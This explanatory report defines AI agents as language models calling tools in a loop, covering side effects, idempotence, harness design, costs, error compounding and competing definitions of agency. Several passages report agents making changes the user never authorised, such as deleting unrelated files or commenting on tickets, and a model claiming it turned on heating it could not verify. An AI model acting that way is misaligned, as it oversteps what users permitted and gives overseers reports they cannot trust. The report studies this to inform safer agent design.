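# What an AI Agent Is: Models and Tools in a Loop, and the Side Effects of Their Actions

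## Functions, side effects and language models

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Programmers use agents to find and fix faults in code, and other people use them to search the web, answer email or book trips. An agent changes things directly when it edits a file, sends a message or moves money, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions affects the world only through what its reader does next. Programmers had words for such changes long before language models existed. Most of those words depend on the distinction between code that only computes a result and code that also does something else.

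### Pure functions and side effects

A function, in programming, is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Here are three, in the programming language Python, for a shop that adds 20% tax to its prices:

```
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2

def add_tax_and_save(price):
    total = price * 1.2
    write_file("total.txt", total)
    return total

def add_tax_and_charge(price, card):
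    total = price * 1.2
    charge(card, total)
    return total
```

For a price of 50, each function returns 60. The first is a **pure function**, which means that its result depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. You can replace `add_tax(50)` with 60 anywhere in the program, and the program will behave as before. Calling the function a thousand times instead of once only affects how long the program takes.

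The second function also writes the total to a file, and the third takes money from a customer's card. Each of these is a **side effect**, which is any change a call makes beyond returning its value. The textbook *Functional Programming in Scala* (extracted in O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. What is functional programming?*) gives a longer list, from changing a variable to drawing on the screen. The list also includes reading from a file, which the stricter definition here excludes. Reading a file breaks the first condition of purity, because the result now depends on what the file holds, but it doesn't change the file.

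**World state** is what a function can depend on or change in this way. For the shop, that means the contents of `total.txt`, the balance on the card and the bank's records of the payment. Once a function reads and changes world state, its inputs alone no longer determine its result. Source Academy's online edition of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a standard textbook, shows this with a bank account that holds 25. A pure function that subtracts an amount from 25 returns 5 every time the amount is 20. A withdrawal function that stores the new balance returns 5 the first time it is given 20 and −15 the second (the textbook's simplified version does not check for an overdraft), so a programmer has to know about earlier withdrawals to predict its result.

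Side effects also make code harder to test, because the returned value may not reflect them. All three of the shop's functions return 60, and a test that checks only that number cannot show whether the customer has paid. *Chapter 1. What is functional programming?*, a set of notes on the Scala textbook, gives a similar example, a function that returns a cup of coffee and charges a credit card. The notes make the function pure by having it return the coffee and a description of the charge, which specifies the card and the amount. Another part of the program then reads the description and contacts the payment company. Language models use tools in much the same way.

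An action is **idempotent** if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Suppose a fault makes the shop's program run the same line twice. If the line is `add_tax_and_save(50)`, the file holds 60 after each call. If the line is `add_tax_and_charge(50, card)`, the customer pays 120 instead of 60. Saving the total is therefore idempotent and charging the card is not, though both have side effects.

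Web services depend heavily on idempotence because networks lose messages and programs send them again. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, classes requests to fetch, replace or delete something as idempotent, but not POST requests, which programs commonly use to create a new order or payment. The classification depends on a request's effect on the server, not on the reply. If a program sends the same request to delete a record twice, the second reply may be that no such record exists, but the server is in the same state as after the first request.

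A sequence of idempotent steps may not be idempotent itself. Suppose a program copies today's price into a field for the old price and then sets today's price to 12. Each step is idempotent. If today's price starts at 10, the first pass leaves an old price of 10 and a new one of 12. A second pass leaves 12 in both fields, so the original price is lost. An agent's work is nearly always a sequence, so it may be unsafe to repeat even if each action is safe to repeat alone.

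### Two senses of "side effect"

In programming, calling something a side effect is not a criticism. *Side effects* (Cafiero, 2025), a chapter for beginners from the University of Vermont, advises programmers to keep side effects to a minimum but accepts that a program may rely on them if this is "correct and by design". The side effect is usually the reason for making the call. A programmer runs `add_tax_and_charge` to make the charge, not just to calculate 50 times 1.2. The AI company Anthropic uses the term in the same way in its developer documentation, where *How tool use works* lists sending an email, writing a file and updating a record as "actions with side effects".

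Research on AI safety has often used "side effect" in a narrower sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. Knocking over a vase in its path is quicker than going around it and carries no penalty. In this usage, only the broken vase is a side effect, whereas a programmer would also count the moved box.

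Amodei and colleagues argued that changes that aren't part of the task tend to be bad on average, though not always, because they disturb a world that people have already arranged somewhat to their liking. The harder problem was defining such a change. They considered penalising the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state, but saw that the robot would then also resist changes made by anything else, including the people in the room. It works better to compare the room with how it would have been had the robot stayed passive, but if a robot is already carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping may not be passive at all.

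The programming sense avoids this problem. In principle, comparing the state of the world with and without a call is enough to show whether the call had a side effect. Applying the narrower sense also requires a record of what somebody wanted or allowed, and people seldom write that down.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) sets 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and lists the changes the user has authorised for each one. A checking program ignores those changes and a few bookkeeping entries, and counts every other change the agent made as "collateral damage". In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and there is a related internal ticket. The agent is authorised to reply, but if it also comments on the ticket, the comment is collateral damage. This is so even if a colleague might have found the comment useful, because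 the measure is based on whether the user authorised a change, not whether it did harm.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorised change. The figure was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but this includes runs from 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first. The checker had no goal to test on those tasks, so it could pass a run that guessed. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates may not describe current agents. I would rely more on this work's definition than on its percentages.

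Some recent work adds an adjective to "side effect" instead of narrowing the term's meaning. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that write code, checks for "harmful side effects" such as deleting unrelated files while otherwise completing the task. This usage is clearer, so from here on "side effect" has its programming sense of any change beyond the returned value, whether or not anyone intended it. This report adds "unintended", "unauthorised" or "harmful" where those words apply.

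### Model calls and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model continues the sequence. In an example from the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, a model given "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly continue with "mat". Many models also accept images, which become tokens in the same way. One round of text in and text out is a **model call**.

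A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog post about building a small agent from scratch, the blogger told a model that a shirt was blue and then, in a second call, asked what colour the shirt was. The model replied that it had no way to know. When the program sent the earlier messages again along with the question, the model answered correctly. A model's **context** is all the text it receives for one call, including instructions, earlier steps and any results.

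A model call on its own changes nothing outside the model, so it meets one of the two conditions for a pure function. In practice it often fails the other condition, that the same input always gives the same output, because the same context can produce different text. In the same blog post, when a request for "the current temperature" named no room, the model sometimes filled in "living room" and sometimes asked which room the user meant.

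Text alone cannot send an email. A model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A **tool** is a function outside the model that lets a program carry out such steps instead. A programmer makes it available by adding its name, a description of what it does and the inputs it needs to the context. To use it, the model writes a **tool call**, which gives the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The **harness**, an ordinary program around the model, picks out the tool call, runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next model call. In the words of Anthropic's documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the function, but the model still only requests it.

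A tool call is therefore like the description of a charge in the coffee example. It names an action but has no effect until other code acts on it. That code makes all of the agent's changes to the world state, which for an agent means everything a tool call can read or change outside the context.

The model's only evidence of what a tool did is the text that the tool returns. Educated Guesswork gave its agent two dummy tools, one for reading the temperature, which always returned 25, and one for turning on the heat, which did nothing. At first the heating tool returned an empty result, and the model called it and then said that it could not control the heating. This was a small model, and a better one might have coped with the empty result. The blogger then made the tool return the sentence "The heat is now on". Asked to heat the living room if it was below 40°C, the model called both tools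 and told the user that it had turned on the heat. No model could have determined from that sentence alone whether the heating tool worked. It would have needed another tool, such as a real thermometer, to check.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness's work into six parts: it presents observations to the model, assembles the context, controls the loop, carries out actions, stores state, and checks and restricts what happens. They argue that an agent's success and safety depend on the pairing of model and harness.

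An **API**, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. A harness commonly reaches its model through an API on the web, and many tools do little more than call the API of another service, such as a calendar or a payment company. The **Model Context Protocol**, or MCP, is an open standard for offering services' tools to agents, so that programmers do not have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and service. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it about a year later to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). The harness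 can present an MCP tool in the context like any other tool, so the model needs no information about the standard.

MCP also uses the vocabulary of side effects to describe tools. An earlier post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that a service can label each tool with hints about whether it only reads, whether its changes destroy something or merely add to it, whether it is idempotent, and whether it deals with an open-ended outside world. A tool without labels is assumed to make destructive changes and to be unsafe to repeat. Nothing guarantees that a tool behaves as its label describes, so a harness must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a server it has reason to trust.

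Engineers now widely define an agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, in wording close to that of *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). A single tool call is not enough, because the harness has to return each result to the model and call it again, so that the next request can depend on what the last one did. There also has to be some point at which the work is finished.

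## How the loop of model and tools runs

The part of the harness that sends each result back to the model can be very short. The complete agent that Educated Guesswork built has fewer than 350 lines of code. Without error handling, the loop looks like this in Python:

```
def run_agent(instructions, request, tools, max_turns):
    context = [instructions, request]
    for turn in range(max_turns):
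        reply = model(context, tools)
        context.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            result = execute(call)
            context.append(result)
    return "Stopped: turn limit reached"
```

When a reply contains no tool call, the harness returns the reply's text to the user. Otherwise it executes the calls and repeats the loop. Each pass through the loop is a **turn**, and the whole loop, from request to stop, is a **run**. All of a run's side effects come from the line with `execute`.

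In symbols, let cₜ be the context at turn t, sₜ the world state, T the list of tools, aₜ the model's reply and rₜ the results:

```
aₜ ~ π(cₜ, T)                  the model produces a reply
(sₜ₊₁, rₜ) = exec(sₜ, aₜ)      the harness executes the tool calls
cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + rₜ            the harness extends the context
```

Here π is the model, and ~ means the reply is partly random. The world state appears only in the second line, so it can influence the next action only through the results rₜ.

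*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a fuller version of the loop, in which the harness also fetches stored notes before each model call and checks each proposed action before running it. The checks can depend on the action's risk, so that a search runs immediately while a payment waits for more evidence or a person's approval.

### A double charge, from request to report

Suppose a shop has charged a customer €40 twice for one order. An employee asks an agent to refund the duplicate, record the refund in a log file and email the customer. The agent has four tools: `list_charges`, `refund_charge`, `append_line` and `send_email`. A run might go as follows.

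| Model call | New text in the context | What the model writes | What other software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's instructions and the employee's request | `list_charges(customer=1182)` | The payment company looks up the charges and changes nothing |
| 2 | Two €40 charges for the same order, `ch_1` at 10:02 and `ch_2` at 10:03, and the customer's email address | `refund_charge("ch_2", 40)` | The payment company returns €40 to the card |
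| 3 | Refund `re_9` succeeded | `append_line("refunds.log", "ch_2, 40 EUR, re_9")` | The harness writes the line to a file on the shop's computer |
| 4 | Line added | `send_email(...)`, with the address and an apology that mentions the refund | The mail service accepts the message and sends it |
| 5 | Message accepted | A report to the employee, with no tool call | The harness displays the report and stops |

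The run takes five model calls and four tool calls, and three of the tool calls change something. When the harness contacts the payment company, it adds the shop's secret key to the request, so the key never has to enter the model's context.

The table lists only the new text, but the harness resends everything from the earlier rows with each model call. By the fifth model call, the context holds the instructions, the request, four tool calls and four results. Each result carries the identifier of the tool call that produced it. Without that identifier, a result such as "Line added" would be hard to interpret.

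The second row depends on what the payment company returned. If it had listed only one charge, the right reply would have been to tell the employee so. A programmer who fixed the steps in advance, as in a workflow, would have had to foresee that case. The refund has to wait for the list of charges, and the email should wait for the refund to succeed, but the log entry and the email don't depend on each other. One reply could contain both tool calls, which is why the code above has an inner loop over tool calls. The run would then need only four model calls.

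### When the loop stops

Most runs stop because the model sends a message without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this rule in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The final message often answers the request, but it may be a question for the user, so the harness can't determine from the stop alone whether the agent has finished the work. If the model had skipped the email but reported sending it, the loop would have ended the same way.

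Harnesses usually limit turns, time, tokens or money, because nothing guarantees that the model will stop calling tools. When a run reaches a limit, it stops, even if the task is unfinished. With `max_turns` set to 3, the agent would refund the customer and write the log entry but not send the email or the report, and the loop has no step that reverses the refund.

A person can also interrupt the loop. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, often paused to ask for confirmation and had a "take control" option. According to Willison, OpenAI staff used that option in their demonstration to enter the credit card details for a purchase themselves.

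Agents sometimes run for too long. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that early versions kept searching when they already had enough results, or looked endlessly for sources that did not exist. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 500 real software repair tasks. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise tasks they are unable to solve. Difficult tasks may also warrant a longer search, but that wouldn't explain why the increase in tokens varied so much between models.

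### Memory and subagents

The context is the agent's short-term memory, and in the basic loop it only grows. Every model has a **context window**, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request and fill the window. When the context passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version, a process called **compaction**. At first the model wrote a summary of the conversation. Codex now uses a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns an encrypted, condensed record.

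Compaction can lose details that matter later. If a summary of the refund run included the refund but omitted `ch_2`, the model would have to look up the charges again to find out which one the agent had refunded.

An agent needs only tools that write to storage and read from it to have long-term memory; the loop stays the same. The file `refunds.log` could store these memories if a later run had a tool for reading it. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan at the start of a run because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which might include the plan. Saving a note is a side effect, and a wrong note can mislead every later run that reads it.

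A **subagent** is another loop, with its own context, that the main agent starts through a tool call. The main agent normally receives only the subagent's final report. If the shop had 200 double charges to handle, the main agent could give each one to a subagent and read 200 short reports instead of every list of charges and every email.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each runs its own searches. On the company's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. Much of that gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on a public test of finding obscure facts online.

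Separate contexts also make coordination harder. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic thought most coding tasks were a poor fit for multiple agents because fewer of their parts can be done independently.

### What a run costs

Resending the whole context at every turn makes long runs expensive. Suppose the instructions and tool list take up 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 200. Five model calls then process 12,000 input tokens in total, while 50 calls process 345,000, nearly 29 times as many.

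Model providers reduce the cost by **caching**. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that part. Bolin explains that caching makes the cost of running the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. A small change near the beginning of the context removes this benefit. An early version of Codex listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, so the provider had to process the context again.

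In June 2025, Anthropic reported that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. In April 2026, Bai and colleagues reported that their coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code.

Anthropic's figure of 4 describes typical use in its own data, whereas Bai and colleagues' figure of 1,200 compares long software repairs with a public collection of chats. The gap between them therefore doesn't imply that agents' consumption rose 300-fold in a year. Bai and colleagues' agents also ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken. I wouldn't treat either figure as current.

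The cost breakdown is more likely to stay the same, because it follows from how the loop works. Bai and colleagues looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that rereading cached context cost more in total than anything else, even though each output token cost about 80 times as much as a cached one.

Costs also vary between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the most expensive runs the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their token use in advance, the estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with the real totals. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026)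 found that careful task descriptions could substantially cut the tokens needed for some coding tasks.

### From ReAct to code and screens

The loop is usually traced to ReAct, a 2022 method whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes how ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and the resulting observations. This let the model gather information and revise its approach partway through a task. Worked examples in the context showed the model this pattern, and its actions were short pieces of ordinary text that a program had to recognise.

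The cycle is still the same, but developers have changed the model and the harness around it. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself by having it practise in interactive environments. Harnesses now have memory, spending limits, approval steps and ways to resume after a failure. The format of actions has also changed, and agents now use three main formats.

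The refund example uses a **structured tool call**. The harness can check each such call against the tool's description before running it, and reject a refund call that has no amount. The payment company can also check who is making the request and record it.

**Writing and running code** gives the model one general tool in place of many specific ones. In the refund example, the model could write a script that lists the charges, picks out the duplicate and refunds it, all within one tool call. That saves turns, but the model receives no output until the script finishes, so it can't change course between listing the charges and refunding one. A script is also harder for the harness to check than a single named action. Coding agents therefore often run code in a **sandbox**, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers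 only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

**Operating a browser or desktop** works even where a service offers no API. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a mouse click or typing. A refund becomes a series of small actions: opening the payment company's website, finding the charge, pressing a button and confirming. Zhu and Cai argue that this makes rules harder to enforce than with structured calls. A harness can easily recognize a structured call to refund €40, but it can't tell what a click will do from its screen position alone.

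### How errors build up

Each extra step is another opportunity for a mistake. If every step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. With a success rate of p per step, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, and the length at which that chance falls to s is

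```
t = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing the whole task drops below one half at the 14th step. At 99%, that happens at the 69th step, so a small improvement in each step allows a task about five times as long. This calculation assumes that the success rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

Agents can correct their mistakes because they see the results of their actions. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step and soon reopened the airline's website to continue. If an agent repaired half its errors this way, a success rate of 95% per step would effectively become 97.5%, and all ten steps of a ten-step task would succeed about 78% of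 the time.

Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on a simulated desktop and 32.8% on the web. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web. The two groups used different models and harnesses, so the web itself may not explain the lower recovery rate. Recovery on desktop tasks rose from 45.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even the newest models in the study are well behind today's.

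Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. This is a correlation, and easier tasks would raise both recovery and completion. Partial recovery was no better than none, perhaps because a single remaining error is enough to make a task fail.

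Feedback helps only if the result reveals the error. If the agent refunded the wrong customer's charge, the payment company would still report success. The agent may also notice a mistake too late, for instance after the customer has read an email about a refund that never happened.

Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its attempts were still free of errors. The researchers then edited the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The same thing happened with larger models, but largely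 not with models that reasoned in writing before answering.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the model could keep a simple counter, writing it down and adding one each time, under conditions where it had failed to keep a running total. The total required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

It is harder to say whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a real task goes on, but Toby Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that it probably falls. Ord had proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk stays constant for each minute a person would need for the work, as with radioactive decay, but withdrew that idea in the later paper.

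Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that comparing success on short and long tasks, as the data behind both conclusions do, cannot determine which conclusion is right. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 99% success rate per step and the other half 90%. On average, agents would complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step ones, though a constant risk would suggest only 39% for the latter. The risk appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task, because most attempts at the hard tasks have failed by the tenth step and most of the remaining ones are at easy tasks.

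Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task was longer. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to work with, not from the request for more steps. A 95% success rate per step, if measured on short tasks, may therefore be too high an estimate for the same steps in a long task.

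## What counts as an agent

The definition of an agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop took shape between 2023 and 2025. Computer scientists had already been using the word for decades to describe a much wider range of things. Companies and researchers still use it in several senses, so the same product can count as an agent in one document but not in another.

### The word before language models

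In 1995, "agent" was already a fashionable term without a settled meaning. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a workshop remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who worked on agents, much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings weren't sure this mattered, as long as people were building useful systems, but they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, misused until it only caused confusion.

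They described a weak and a strong sense of the word. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system that works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or people, responds promptly to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In the strong sense, its designers also think of it in terms normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

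One of their examples of the weak sense, a softbot (software robot), looks a lot like a modern coding agent. It acted by issuing commands such as `mv`, which moves a file, and gathered information with commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Coding agents run the same commands, but a language model chooses them.

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of the leading AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a software agent, reading a file can count as perceiving and writing one as acting. The agent's choice of action can depend on everything it has perceived so far, which Russell and Norvig call the percept sequence. In a language-model agent's run, the context holds this sequence, at least until compaction shortens it.

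Russell and Norvig intended "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They pointed out that a pocket calculator fits their definition, because it perceives the keys for "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4". But they thought that describing calculators this way wouldn't help anyone understand them better. They considered the term most useful for systems that had difficult decisions to make.

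Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, without mentioning sensors. Its examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. Another section, *Agents*, adds wind and gravity, then distinguishes purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to reach them. Whether an agent counts as purposive is a modelling choice, since a dog may be purposive for one application and not for another.

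### Tools in a loop

The current definition first appeared as a joke. According to Willison, Josh Bickett posted a picture in November 2023 of a bell curve of IQ scores, with a cartoon character at each end and one in the middle. The characters at both ends called an agent "An LLM in a loop with an objective" (an LLM is a large language model). The tearful character in the middle had a complicated flowchart with sensors, effectors and a learning element. Bickett's definition included the loop and the goal but not the tools.

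Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, separated agents from workflows. In a **workflow**, the model and its tools follow paths that a programmer fixed in the code. In an **agent**, the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. A program that has a model write marketing copy and then translate it is a workflow, because the two steps always happen in that order. Anthropic advised developers to choose the simplest system that would do the job. It considered workflows more predictable, and recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

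The boundary is less clear in some of Anthropic's other examples of workflows. In one, called routing, a model classifies a customer's message and the program passes it to the matching set of instructions and tools. The programmer wrote all the branches, but the model's answer determines which one the program takes. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", according to *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025). That definition seems to include routers. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who accepted in 2024 that there was a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is.

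In another of Anthropic's workflows, a model splits a task into parts that nobody fixed in advance and gives each part to a separate model call. Six months later, Anthropic described its research system as a group of agents, although a lead model divides up the work there too. The labels may differ because the research system runs in a loop. Its lead model can read what its subagents found and start more searches, whereas the workflow's central model only has to split the task, delegate the parts and combine the results.

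Shorter definitions followed in 2025, and Willison collected several in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. In May, Hannah Moran of Anthropic told a workshop that "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Two weeks later, the software engineer Solomon Hykes told a conference that "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". His diagram had one arrow for actions, from the model to the environment, and another for feedback, back to the model. Willison liked this version because it joined the loop to the older textbook idea of acting in an environment. It is also the only one of these short definitions that mentions side effects, although "wrecking" makes most of them sound worse than they are.

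Willison once asked people on Twitter for definitions of "agent" and received 211, which Google's model Gemini sorted into 13 groups. In September 2025, he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He included the goal because the loop has to stop somewhere. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but didn't because a main agent can set a subagent's goal. He claimed agreement only among people who build software with language models, and expected others to keep using the word differently.

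### Rival definitions

OpenAI defines an agent by what it does for the user. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". OpenAI's press material from October 2025 describes an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Neither definition includes tools or a loop. Willison found this definition vague and complained that OpenAI used the word "agent" inconsistently. Its "ChatGPT agent" was a feature for operating a web browser, while its Agents SDK was a programming kit much closer to the idea of tools in a loop.

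OpenAI's wording suits customers, who mostly want to know whether they can hand over a task and leave. But it doesn't specify how much independence an agent needs. OpenAI called Operator its first agent even though Operator often paused for confirmation.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a higher standard in October 2025, when he described an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". He said the agents of the time didn't work by that standard. They couldn't remember what someone told them or keep learning on the job, and he thought fixing such problems would take about a decade. Much of Willison's disagreement with him was about what the word "agent" means. Willison agreed that an agent of that kind would not arrive in 2025, but replied that coding agents were already very good at running tools in a loop.

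The comparison with a person is much older than language models. Steve Jobs predicted in 1984 that computers would become agents, as if a "little person" inside the box had started anticipating what the user wanted. Willison objects to calling agents replacements for staff because a program, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for a mistake. The two definitions also differ in practice, since a better model could turn a program into an agent in Karpathy's sense without any change to the loop.

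*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how its customers use agents, uses a broader definition. It counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools for acting, such as running code or calling external APIs, and requires neither a loop nor a goal. Anthropic chose this definition because it can count tool calls but can't observe most loops, since it receives separate requests from its customers' programs and can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same run.

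A footnote in the study describes this definition as compatible with Russell and Norvig's and with Willison's. The three overlap, but Anthropic's also covers a program that makes one model call, executes one tool call and stops. The study also states that there is no agreed definition of an agent, though Willison had concluded five months earlier that engineers were close to having one.

Guo and colleagues try to reconcile the older and newer definitions by separating what an agent does from how engineers build it. They define an agent by its function, as any system that perceives, keeps track of the task, decides, acts and adjusts to feedback in pursuit of a goal. This definition excludes a single model call and a fixed script, because neither changes its behaviour in response to new observations. A language model paired with a harness is one way to build an agent.

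### Agency by degrees

Some researchers avoid drawing a line and treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase it:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
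- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of reviewing the research on a subject. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks out the relevant papers and writes up the findings. A more agentic system does all of this itself once the user gives it the subject.

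Only one of the four characteristics, directness of impact, is about effects on the world, and it doesn't measure their size. A refund of €1 and a refund of €1 million are equally direct if nobody has to approve them. Bad medical advice is less direct than either, because the patient has to act on it, but it could do far more harm.

The characteristics can also be hard to apply. Chan and colleagues write that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Yet a robot that welds car doors affects the world directly. Chan and colleagues seem to deny it agency because its effects are narrow in range, which isn't one of the four characteristics.

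Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a closed world such as a game. In a mediated one, people have to act on what the system produces, and in a physical one, the system can move objects itself.

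| Ability to change the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores 1 for efficacy, since it can affect only the game. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3 and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4. The car also has the highest autonomy of the four, but it is less general than either language model.

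These environments don't fit online services very well. An agent that refunds a customer through a payment company's API isn't in a simulation, needs nobody to carry out the refund and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude with tools mainly in the mediated environment, but note that API calls let it affect the world more directly. Much of what agents now do to files, accounts and inboxes is similarly hard to classify.

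Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a mathematical measure of efficacy called empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 for how far a system's actions can influence what it will perceive later. This would miss many side effects. If a mail service returns "Message accepted" whatever an email contains, the wording doesn't affect what the agent perceives next, though it may matter a great deal to the recipient. They present the efficacy scale as a starting point and suggest that it could also account for speed, scale and whether an action is reversible.

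*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator (level 1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) and observer (5). The levels describe how the user supervises the agent, not what the agent's actions affect. A user could be an observer of an agent that dims the lights or of one that trades shares. The level can also change while the tools stay the same. The shop with the double charge could have an employee approve every refund, or it could let the agent issue refunds and have an employee check the log on Fridays.

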